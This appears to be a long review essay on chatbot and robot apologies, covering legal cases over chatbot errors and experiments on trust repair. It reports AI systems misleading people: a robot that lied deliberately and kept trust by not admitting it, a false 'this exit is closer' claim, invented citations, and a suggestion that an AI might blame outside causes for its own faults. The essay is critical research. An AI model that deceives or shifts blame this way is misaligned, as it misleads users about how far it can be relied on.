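The toddler comparison could extend to apologies, since toddlers also say sorry before they understand what they did wrong, but it is weaker on what the speaker has at stake. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that only something others can sanction can make assertions. As Williams and Bayne explain the view, listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots might meet the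 first two conditions but none meets the last. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaint button, and so responds to criticism without being harmed by it.

Williams and Bayne treat meeting two of the three conditions as a sign of proto-assertion. That seems reasonable for statements, since a thermometer can be accurate with nothing to lose. The third condition, having something to lose, matters more for a promise to do better. In the economists' model, the promise in an apology is credible because the firm will suffer if it fails again. Another failure can hurt a chatbot's owner in this way, but there is no obvious way for it to hurt the chatbot.

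The premise about first-person beliefs is hard to test. The example of hearing "I am angry" shows that copying first-person language isn't enough to produce beliefs about oneself, but it leaves open whether a language model could acquire them in some other way.

The premise that chatbots don't remember past chats is weaker now. Magnus and colleagues wrote that many chatbots kept nothing once the user closed the window, though they noted that better versions could draw on earlier exchanges. An assistant that remembers across chats has some means of keeping a promise to check every reference from now on. But a note stored for one student doesn't help the next, who may get the same invented article. Magnus and colleagues would add that following a stored note isn't a change of heart. That objection matters to a student who feels lied to, but it matters little to one who only wants real references.

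The same three philosophers helped to write *Who's Sorry Now*, the study of which chatbot apologies people prefer. It treats chatbots' outputs as "quasi-apologies", although the three reject quasi-apology elsewhere. The two positions are compatible because the study requires only words that would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely, and people can prefer one such wording to another whether or not anyone has apologised.

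### Who owes the apology

Smith's third feature requires the apology to come from the party responsible. If that can't be the chatbot, the obvious candidate is the company that runs it. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear equivalent of the father, because software generates its sentences with no person directly involved.

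In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that sometimes nobody is responsible for a chatbot's errors. He imagines a future Alexa whose manual warns that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if it tells you that the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn on the oven at six, Löhr says that Amazon isn't answerable, because the product is working as described and no engineer controls what it says. Alexa doesn't seem able to answer for these errors either, so no one is in a position to give the apology the user wants. Löhr's preferred solution is to broaden the idea of responsibility to include the chatbot.

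That would suit the companies well. His example also relies heavily on the warning in the manual, since Amazon chose to sell a device that hadn't finished learning and could answer for that choice. Löhr would reply that he means what one speaker owes another in conversation, not legal liability. Courts deal only with liability, and in two cases about companies' own websites they found someone responsible without much difficulty.

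In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also said it had provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt reported not accepting it.

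The airline had acknowledged the error, indicated that it would fix it and offered some compensation, but it wouldn't accept responsibility. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, more than three times the value of the coupon.

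A German court examined in more detail what a company must do after an error. In April 2025, a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, told an enquirer that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had a specialist qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter, and the company switched the chatbot off at once. It later added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. In its reply to the association, the company admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to sign an undertaking that would have imposed a penalty for any repeat.

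In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company and threatened it with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further culpable breach. The company had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The judges answered that it was a technical tool under the company's control, and cited how easily it was repaired as proof. The easy repair complicates Löhr's argument, because a company that can't predict its chatbot's individual sentences may still be able to stop it from making a particular kind of claim. The court did not decide whether the same would hold if a user had provoked the false answer with leading questions, and it allowed an appeal. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June 2026.

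The judges presumed a risk of repetition from the original violation. They held that regret and a repair were not enough to remove that risk, which normally requires an undertaking backed by a penalty. Such an undertaking serves the same purpose as the penalty in the economists' model.

A Chinese case ended differently. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus, insisted on it, and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. According to City News Service, the court reasoned that an AI lacks the capacity for civil rights and so can't make a legally recognised expression of intent. Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat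 generative AI as a service and ask whether the provider was at fault, so an error alone doesn't make the provider liable.

All three courts refused to treat the chatbot as a legal person. In Canada and Germany, this made the company responsible for its chatbot's false statements, while in China it meant that nobody was bound by the chatbot's promise. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. An airline knows its own refund policy and a clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, but the provider of a general assistant can't check every claim about every university. The case of the student with the false citation is closer to the Hangzhou case. Under that court's reasoning, the assistant's promise that "from now on I will check every reference" would not bind the company that runs it.

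DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may effectively be making companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. The Canadian tribunal did ask whether the airline had taken reasonable care, but it decided that the airline hadn't on the basis of little more than the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. The law firm knew of no similar American ruling as of June 2026. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they may still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts, another law firm.

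Users may not divide the blame as courts do. Harland and colleagues report that people hold mixed beliefs about whether machines can reason morally. Moffatt and the Hangzhou user both brought claims against the company, but people who go to court are not typical users, and neither could have sued the chatbot. Magnus and colleagues argue that designers should want users to know who is responsible for a failure. A chatbot that writes "that was my fault" makes this less clear, and a customer who accepts the apology may not think to ask the company for a refund.

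## Experiments in which people rate apologies

Most users read a chatbot's apology, form an opinion of it, and either keep using the chatbot or stop. The simplest way to study that opinion is to show people the same failure with different replies, then ask which reply they prefer or how much they trust the system afterwards.

### Rote, explanatory and empathic apologies

For *Who's Sorry Now*, a team from IBM Research and the University at Albany had 162 paid online workers read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one story, the chatbot gets the time of her booking wrong because it overlooked a time zone. In another, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In the third, the chatbot cites an article on mindfulness and productivity that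 doesn't exist.

After Alice objected, participants compared two apologies and chose one. The team had written three kinds for each story, stressing different features from Smith's list. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, and the empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm. In the story about the invented article, the explanatory apology said the chatbot makes mistakes because it generates responses from patterns in its training data without verifying them in real time. The empathic one said inaccurate citations can lead to frustration, wasted time and doubts about academic honesty. The same correction followed every apology, and Alice always accepted it with "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!"

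| Chatbot's error | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Between every pair |
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Between every pair |
| Gendered career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

The team concluded that people generally prefer explanatory apologies, but participants clearly preferred them in only one story, the one about the booking. In the story about the invented article, the closest to a clear result was a preference for the explanatory apology over the rote one. Its p-value was 0.04, which missed the threshold of about 0.017 that the team had set because it was making three comparisons. Each kind of error also had only one story. People may want explanations for factual errors in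 general, or they may just have liked the explanation in the booking story, which was short and specific. The explanation for the invented article was closer to a general disclaimer.

The preference was also fairly mild. The team's percentages for people's reasons imply that participants chose the explanatory apology in about 60% of the comparisons where it appeared, the empathic one in 49% and the rote one in 41%. If nobody had cared about the wording, all three figures would be close to 50%. A company that replaced every "I'm sorry" with an explanation would still go against the wishes of a large minority.

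The minority who chose the rote apology usually said that it was short and direct (61% of those choices). Those who chose the explanatory apology most often said that they liked having an explanation (51%), and those who chose the empathic one said that it acknowledged the effect of the error (26%) or sounded sincere and warm (25%).

Participants who rejected the explanatory apology most often complained that it gave unnecessary information (19% of rejections), and next most often that it made excuses or shifted blame (12%). In the career story, the chatbot attributed its suggestion to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants saw this as an attempt to justify sexism.

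In another 7% of rejections, people said that the explanation made the chatbot less credible. That reaction seems right for the invented article, because the chatbot says that it writes references without verifying them and then offers another one in the next sentence. A student who believed the explanation would check the new reference before using it, and would probably check the earlier ones too.

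Participants rarely mentioned trust when explaining their choices. They gave trustworthiness as a reason 4.5% of the time when they chose an explanatory apology, and said the apology built trust less than 3% of the time when they chose an empathic one. In only one of more than 500 choices of the explanatory apology did a participant mention being more likely to use the chatbot again. Participants were mostly picking the wording they would rather read, which was all the team had asked them to do.

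The team separately asked whether people would trust a chatbot to be right next time if it had made each of these errors. Participants were more willing to trust it after the wrong booking time than after the career advice or the invented article. But every participant saw all three apologies for every error, so we can tell from their answers how the error affected trust, but not whether any apology helped. When participants explained their reactions to the invented article, they said in about 20% of comments that trust would depend on how the chatbot performed from then on, expressed distrust in 18%, and mentioned using it differently in 15%. That looks like a healthy response to one invented reference, whatever apology came with it.

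About two thirds of the comments on whether chatbots are like people described them as lacking human qualities such as emotions. But participants who credited chatbots with less agency were more likely to choose the empathic apology. The team suggests this may be because social cues matter more to people who think they are talking to a machine. A high rating for an empathic apology therefore doesn't mean that people believed the chatbot felt regret.

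### When the correction fails

An earlier experiment by the same lead researcher shows why it matters that Alice was always satisfied. In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) asked 203 people to compare eight ways a chatbot could recover after misunderstanding a request, and collected 1,624 choices. In one story, a customer wants to add her daughter to her credit card, but the bank's chatbot interprets this as a request to add a new card. The chatbot could, for example, ask her to repeat the request, offer a menu of possible meanings, point out the words it hadn't understood, or hand her over to a human. The customer's second attempt worked in half of the conversations, and the chatbot failed again in the rest.

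The menu ranked above all seven alternatives. One participant liked that it ended the conversation sooner "instead of stringing me along". Much of the ranking among the other seven depended on whether the second attempt worked. Handing over to a human ranked last if that attempt worked and second if it failed. Asking the customer to repeat herself was much more popular when doing so solved the problem.

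If the outcome can reorder people's preferences that much, the ranking of the three apologies may hold only for chatbots whose corrections are right. An unreliable chatbot often gets the correction wrong too. If an assistant invents 40 of every 100 references, the replacement would be false two times in five, and Alice would have to complain again. By then, an "I'm so sorry" that sounded warm the first time might annoy her, and so might an explanation she had already read.

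Participants also couldn't know how often Alice's chatbot went wrong, so their choices can't show whether it deserved any trust. The same is true of every experiment that shows people one failure and measures only their opinion.

### Apologies compared with practical remedies

Researchers were comparing apologies with more practical remedies well before language models. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) gave 317 people a story in which Chris, who has hurt a knee, asks a robot to fetch a Coke and it brings a Sprite. Depending on the version, the robot then apologises, lets Chris have the drink for free, offers to go back or to look at a picture of a Coke, or just says "OK".

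Participants rated the service from Chris's point of view because, according to Lee and colleagues, people give less polite, more candid answers about somebody else. When the robot just said "OK", the mistake lowered Chris's presumed satisfaction from 4.64 to 2.16 on a five-point scale. The remedies made this drop smaller. People who value a good relationship with waiters and other staff responded best to the apology, while people who mainly want efficient service responded best to the free drink.

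*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) summarises the comparison between the free drink and the apology. The free drink led to higher satisfaction, while the apology led to higher ratings for politeness, trust, competence and willingness to return. Chris ended up with the same wrong drink either way, so the apology made the robot seem more competent without improving its performance.

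In half of the versions, Lee and colleagues also had the robot warn Chris, before it set off, that it might be hard to tell Coke from other sodas. The warning also reduced the damage, and de Visser and colleagues later called this approach trust dampening. For someone who wanted a Coke, the warning was probably the most useful thing the robot said, because Chris learned about a specific weakness in time to do something about it.

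Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, updated the comparison with 357 people who used a shop's customer-service chatbot themselves instead of answering on behalf of Chris or Alice. The chatbot misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all, and then used one of four strategies. Two were human-like, namely apologising and asking the user questions. The other two came from research on explaining AI decisions. A "local explanation" shows how much particular parts of the request contributed to the chatbot's interpretation, and "counterfactual options" give the user alternatives to pick from.

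The apology, the explanation and the options all left people with more trust than no repair did, but asking questions did not. In the university's illustration of the strategies, the question is "Could you please point out where I made an error?", which leaves the user to find the mistake. Overall, the human-like and system-like strategies worked equally well. If a display of word weights can restore as much trust as remorse, remorse may not be what makes apologies work here. Perhaps people mainly want a sign that the chatbot has noticed the problem and is dealing with it.

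The same two researchers later published a journal article on the same four strategies, with 261 participants. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, trust again recovered to a similar degree after human-like and system-like repairs, but significantly more people kept using the chatbot after the explanations. The conference paper and the article overlap heavily and may share some participants, so their matching results on trust shouldn't count as two independent findings.

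People rated the two kinds of repair equally good on the questionnaire, but the two differed in continued use. The finding on continued use is new, and it is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, because ratings alone would not have shown the difference.

### Who takes the blame

Many apologies include a statement of who or what was at fault. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, had 193 people play a stock-market game in which an AI agent advised them on 40 investment choices. For some players the agent had a human icon and called itself "I", while for others it had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. After bad advice, it either took full responsibility or partly blamed something external, such as abnormal conditions. Taking full responsibility repaired trust better when the agent was human-like, but partly blaming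 something external worked better when it was machine-like.

A possible reason is that people expect a person to learn from a mistake but think of a machine's abilities as fixed. An algorithm that says "the fault was mine" is then admitting to a permanent defect. A follow-up with 150 players, *I believe AI can learn from the error* (2023), varied whether people thought of AI as fixed or able to improve. Trust fell less among those who thought that it could improve. It also fell less when the agent blamed something external, and external blame restored trust most among people who thought of AI as fixed. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a fault in a machine that can't learn will come back and an odd day on the market may not. But it leaves them dependent on the machine's own account of whose fault it was. (Whether blame also changes how much advice people go on to take is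 a separate question.)

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, found a different pattern among 512 participants in China. Participants imagined asking an AI doctor about fish oil and read advice that conflicted with what they already knew. In a second reply, the AI blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for not providing enough information. Half saw a human-like doctor on screen, and half saw an ordinary ChatGPT window. The table gives their average trust after the second reply, on a seven-point scale.

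| | AI blames itself | AI blames the user |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like doctor | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Plain chat window | 3.96 | 3.49 |

Blaming the user did not lower ratings of the human-like doctor, but it lowered ratings of the plain chat window by about half a point. In Kim and Song's experiment, by contrast, a human-like AI repaired less trust when it blamed something other than itself. Chen and colleagues cite that experiment as having found the opposite.

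Some of the disagreement may come from the word "external", which covers excuses as different as telling an investor that the market behaved oddly and telling a patient that the bad advice was the patient's own fault. The studies also differed in their stakes and countries. On this evidence, a designer can't assume that either kind of blame suits human-like assistants in general.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, trust averaged 5.35 at the start, 3.19 after the bad advice and 3.88 after the reply, so people regained about a third of the trust they had lost. The choice of whom to blame changed the average by only 0.22. Every participant saw some attempt at recovery, so part of the rise may have come simply from the AI answering again.

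The AI doctor's replies also differed in the help they offered. Some gave dosages and links to further information, while others offered sympathy, in phrases such as "I'll always be here with you". People trusted the sympathetic doctor slightly more (3.98 against 3.77), even though one of the three questions behind the score was whether the doctor was competent and reliable. The whole advantage came from the human-like version, as sympathy and information did equally well in the plain chat window. This result is worrying because patients can check a dosage or a link but not a promise to always be there.

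Mahmood and colleagues tested another external excuse, blaming the engineers. Their 37 participants, mostly young women, did simulated shopping with five voice assistants. Each assistant confused two things whose names sound the same, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and got it right on the second try. One assistant only said "Let's try that again". The other four apologised, either seriously or with a joke, and blamed either themselves or an engineering team that "must have made an error".

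The assistant that apologised seriously and blamed itself got the best ratings, and Mahmood and colleagues recommend owning mistakes sincerely. Compared with the assistant that never apologised, though, people clearly liked it more (4.26 against 3.81 out of 5) but didn't find it clearly more intelligent or satisfying, and weren't clearly more willing to use it. An experiment with 37 people could easily miss modest gains of that kind. People were clearly less willing to use an assistant that apologised seriously but blamed the engineers than one that never apologised (3.24 against 3.81).

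Participants marked down the assistant that pointed to the humans behind it, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that the company should answer for its chatbot's errors. Yet many users seem to think that people are in charge, since about 31% of the comments on responsibility in *Who's Sorry Now* attributed control to the humans behind the AI. The assistant may have done badly because its explanation was guesswork and sounded like an excuse. An assistant could instead say that the company is responsible and explain how to claim a refund, but none of these experiments tried that wording.

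### Apologising for a lie

The failures described so far were mistakes, but in *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) a robot deceived people deliberately. Participants imagined or simulated rushing a friend to hospital by car. The robot assistant falsely told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, it gave one of several replies, ranging from no apology to an emotional plea for forgiveness.

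None of the replies fully restored trust, and the most effective was a bare "I'm sorry" that didn't admit to any deception. It likely worked best because people assume that a robot that gives them false information has malfunctioned, and a bare apology doesn't correct that assumption. In the accountant experiments, people forgave ignorance much more readily than cheating, and here they seem to have mistaken a lie for ignorance because nobody told them otherwise. Among participants whose robot did admit the deception, the most effective reply explained why the robot had lied.

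So the robot kept more trust by withholding the one fact that its passengers most needed in order to judge it.

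## Experiments that measure whether people rely on the system again

How much users like a chatbot's apology may not predict whether they follow its next answer. Some researchers therefore give people another decision to make with the system's help and record whether they follow its advice.

When the decision is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

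Suppose you guess that a crate weighs 100 kg, an assistant says 200 kg, and you settle on 140 kg. You moved 40 kg out of a possible 100, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if you had ignored the assistant and 1 if you had adopted its figure. The measure is unreliable when the first guess is close to the advice, because a change of a kilogram or two can then give an extreme value. It also doesn't reflect whether the advice was good. You score 0.4 whether the crate weighs 190 kg, in which case you should have listened more, or 90 kg, in which case you should not have listened.

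### Human and machine advisers

People seem to stop relying on a machine sooner than on a person after bad advice. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a University of Wisconsin experiment in which 160 undergraduates made forecasts for scheduling hospital rooms, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist. The students reported equal trust in the two at the start. Halfway through the 14 rounds, the adviser gave faulty advice, and many of the students advised by the computer then ignored its advice.

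Two later experiments added apologies. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consulting firm's summary of the research, reports that participants took advice from an AI or a human expert on weights, which have a right answer, or on attractiveness scores, which don't. The adviser gave accurate estimates and then made a large error. It then said nothing, simply apologised, apologised and admitted a limitation, or apologised and blamed an external cause.

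When the adviser erred and apologised, the weight of advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. If you had given both a weight of 0.7, with a first guess of 100 and advice of 200, your final answer would have dropped from 170 to 125 with the AI and to 136 with the human. But it wasn't clear that people's stated confidence in the advice fell further for the AI.

A simple apology from the AI restored neither reliance nor confidence. Giving a cause helped restore reliance when people were estimating weights, but not when they were scoring attractiveness. Blaming an outside cause worked better than admitting a limitation. This fits the result for machine-like agents in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, but Mahmood and colleagues found that users of voice assistants preferred the assistant to blame itself.

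The wording of the two explanations makes this result less encouraging than it sounds. In one, the AI admitted that it did not yet support certain features of the image. In the other, it said that the data it was given hadn't included similar images. Both mean that the AI will probably get similar images wrong again, and only the first implied that it would improve. Yet people went back to relying on the AI more readily when it blamed its data. A good response would have been to rely on it less for similar images and return to relying on it for the rest, but an overall rise in the weight of advice can't show whether people did this.

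According to OwnYourAI, the researchers also suggest that it might sometimes be acceptable for an AI to blame an outside cause for its own fault, for example to keep people calm while using a navigation aid in a high-stakes situation. Navigation seems a poor example, because the *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its crew relied on a faulty navigation system.

### The timing of a robot's apology

The best-known behavioural result is older and comes from a simulated fire. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), participants followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. The robot either went straight there or took a detour through another room. Then a fire alarm sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit, take a marked exit nearby, or find another way out. The team analysed data from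 319 participants.

With no apology, 71% followed the robot if it had gone straight to the meeting room and 24% if it had taken the detour. An apology right after the detour ("I'm very sorry it took so long to get here") had no clear effect. A nearly identical apology during the fire raised the share who followed to about the level for the robot that had gone straight to the room. The results were similar when the robot promised to be a better guide instead. An empty speech bubble during the fire had little effect, so the apology and the promise didn't work just by attracting attention.

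Robinette and colleagues think a promise about "next time" is weak because next time may never come, whereas "this time" commits the robot to something now. In their results, early and late promises differed clearly from each other, but early and late apologies did not (p = 0.089).

In a follow-up with 558 people, Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, found the timing effect again. About 23% followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. They also varied the conditions to find out why:

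| Condition | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| Early message | 23% |
| Late message, on screen throughout | 70% |
| Late message, 5 seconds | 68% |
| Late message, 3 seconds | 53% |
| Early message, no emergency | 42% |
| Late message, no emergency | 50% |

Without the emergency, whether the message came early or late no longer made a clear difference. Most people aren't in an emergency when they use a chatbot, so the advice to delay the apology until the next decision may not apply to them.

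The size of the effect is also doubtful, because Nayyar and Wagner dropped 234 people who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. The late message stayed visible as long as the robot was in view, so people who followed the robot had more time to read it than people who ran the other way. The exclusions may therefore have removed more of those who ignored the robot, which would raise the percentage who followed it after the late message. Limiting the message to three seconds did reduce that percentage, as expected if the exclusions had raised it, but it was still well above 23%, so some of the timing effect is probably real.

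It's hard to say whether anyone in the original experiment was right to follow the robot, because its exit and the nearby marked exit were about equally far away. Of the 149 people who ignored the robot, 144 got out anyway, so trusting it again made little difference. In one version, the robot said "This exit is closer", which also restored reliance, although the exit wasn't closer and participants didn't check. In a real building, they would have been relying on a false claim from a robot that had just taken them the wrong way.

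Robinette and colleagues suggest that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the next time someone has to decide whether to trust it. If an assistant has given a student a false reference for an essay, waiting would be a bad idea, because the student may hand in the essay before learning of the mistake.

Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that early repair tended to work better. Their participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant based on a language model, and trusted it more when it told them about its mistakes than when it attempted no repair. The two findings may be compatible, because someone building a car has to decide almost immediately whether to follow the next instruction, so an early message also comes just before a decision. Klein and colleagues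 take their result as support for calibrated trust, but higher trust is better calibrated only if the assistant's remaining instructions were good enough to justify it.

### Chatbots that correct themselves

After an error, many users must next decide whether to believe the correction. For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly bot that made small talk about things like favourite dishes. Drew then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from a webpage, an expert chatbot named Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

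| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All the scores come from seven-point scales. The corrections worked about equally well, but people thought better of Drew if it had corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that did not damage Drew's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end, and Drew had made an error in every group. The experiment therefore shows that Drew had more credibility after correcting itself than after an outside correction, but not that self-correction prevented any damage.

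Some of that advantage might be deserved in real life. A chatbot that catches its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't, and when someone else points out a mistake, you may reasonably suspect that the chatbot would never have noticed it. But in this experiment, self-correction was not evidence of greater reliability, because the chatbot was equally reliable in all three groups. One participant concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the experimenters had decided in advance which Drew would correct itself.

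Accepting a correction is a kind of reliance, and here participants relied on a true correction. Sen and Lee never had Drew replace one false claim with another, so we don't know whether participants would have noticed a false correction. Sen and Lee also didn't test whether participants took Drew's advice on a new question.

Their result on rapport makes this gap more worrying. When Drew itself made the correction, people who had told it more about themselves tended to change their minds more (a correlation of 0.38). There was almost no such relationship when the correction came from the webpage or Dr. Kerry. Sen and Lee recommend building rapport to make later corrections more effective, but it might make false corrections more effective too.

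### When the system really does improve

In most of these experiments the system fails once, but in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) the AI gets worse and then better. The 300 participants saw pictures of shapes or animals, each with an AI's identification, and judged whether it was right. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as a cow, and others showed obscure animals or invented shapes. The AI was right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten, and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it showed an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, an announcement that its model had been updated, or no message.

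On a seven-point questionnaire, final trust was about 0.7 points higher after the announcement of an update than after no message, and higher than it had been before the errors. The figures imply that an apology raised final trust by only about 0.3 points over no message, which could easily be chance with 30 people per group for each kind of picture. Trust was clearly higher after an apology than after a denial, but Pareek and colleagues report no clear advantage for apology over no message.

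The update message shows why later accuracy matters. The AI was a simulation, so there was no model to update, but the experimenters did raise its accuracy, so people who believed the message were right to expect better answers. If accuracy had stayed at 20%, the message would have misled them, and they might have had trouble finding out, because participants' judgments of whether the AI was right about the unfamiliar pictures were correct only about half the time, no better than chance.

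Participants did use one sensible clue, which was whether the AI had just identified a familiar picture correctly. If it had, the odds that they would accept its answer on the next unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high. An AI that mistakes a rectangle for a circle is probably unreliable on more obscure shapes too. But this kind of clue would be misleading for a chatbot that spells perfectly and invents references.

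Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) studied a milder failure in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, an experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, including a wrong answer to the third. Participants saw confidence scores, received explanations of what the system could do, or had some feedback and control. After each answer, they rated their trust in the model and the answer's reliability.

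Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. The three groups didn't differ. Since everyone received some form of help, trust might have recovered just as well without any. With about 23 people per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference between groups.

Trust can recover slowly after an error even when people judge the model fairly. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the model estimates its accuracy by counting its answers, plus one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to avoid jumping to conclusions. If the model gets only the third answer wrong, the estimate is 75% after two answers, 60% after three, 83% after ten and 91% after twenty. The recovery that Martell and colleagues found has much the same shape. However, participants' trust in the model recovered much more slowly than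 their ratings of its answers, and some remained distrustful even though it kept getting the answers right, which does suggest too little trust. These are all ratings, though, and participants may have been more willing to use the model than to rate it highly.

### Testing whether restored reliance is deserved

Hardly any of this research shows whether an apology leads people to follow good advice again or bad advice. The simulated fire had no wrong exit, Sen and Lee's corrections were all true, and Martell and colleagues collected only ratings. Pareek and colleagues came closest, because they recorded whether people accepted right and wrong answers after each kind of message. But they compared the messages only on the trust questionnaire. The AI was also right 80% of the time after every message, so they couldn't test what an apology does when the system hasn't improved.

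An experiment that answered the question would vary the apology and the assistant's later accuracy independently. All participants would see the assistant make the same error and correct it, and a random half would also get an apology. The researchers would then randomly assign half of each group to continue with an assistant that is right 90% of the time and the other half with one that is right 40% of the time. For every new question, they would record the participant's first estimate, the advice and the final estimate, and calculate the weight of advice separately for correct and incorrect advice.

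Some invented numbers show why the separate scores matter. Suppose that the true answer is always 80 kg and the user's first guess is always 70 kg. Correct advice is 80 kg and wrong advice is 50 kg. If the user gives all advice the same weight *w*, and a fraction *p* of it is correct, the average error in kilograms is

10 + *w*(20 − 30*p*).

Relying more on the assistant reduces the error if more than two thirds of its advice is correct, and increases it otherwise. The table gives the average error for three users. Someone who ignores the assistant has an average error of 10 kg.

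| Later accuracy | Weight of 0.3 on all advice | Weight of 0.5 on all advice | 0.5 on correct advice, 0.1 on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.9 kg | 6.5 kg | 5.7 kg |
| 40% | 12.4 kg | 14.0 kg | 9.2 kg |

An apology that raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 for all advice would help users of the better assistant and hurt users of the worse one. With the worse assistant, only the selective user does better than someone who ignores the advice. But that user's average weight of advice is only 0.26, lower than the 0.3 in the first column. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that an apology that made people this selective had failed, even though it had prevented some of their worst errors.

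If the apology is the same in both accuracy groups, users can't tell from it which assistant they have when the next piece of advice arrives. Any difference between the groups must come from what users see afterwards or what they already know about the questions. The researchers should therefore track the weight of advice from one question to the next, to see whether people who heard the apology take longer to stop relying on the assistant that is right 40% of the time.

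Researchers could also test an apology that names the system's weakness. Suppose an AI assistant overestimates the weight of anything photographed from below and admits this after its first error. A useful admission would make people rely on it less for photographs taken from below, while their reliance on it for other photographs recovered.

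## Experiments with repeated failures

Most experiments in which an AI system fails, apologises and then fails again use robots, because an experimenter can script every error and participants can see at once that a robot has dropped something. A student who gets an invented reference from a chatbot, by contrast, may not find out for days, or ever, so some chatbot failures never affect trust. Participants in the robot experiments also can't switch to another robot, and the robot usually repeats its apology word for word.

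Even after one failure, apologies from robots have a mixed record. In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert counted three robot studies in which an apology repaired trust, three in which it made no difference and one in which it did harm. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Esterwood's later analysis of 22 studies also found that apologies don't always work.

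### A warehouse robot that keeps picking the wrong box

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, have run several experiments in the same simulated warehouse. A robot picks ten boxes from a pile, and the participant approves or rejects each one by comparing its serial number with the number on a screen. The robot picks the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth tries, so it is right 70% of the time. Esterwood and Robert chose that rate because earlier research had found that automation improves performance only if it is right more than 67% of the time.

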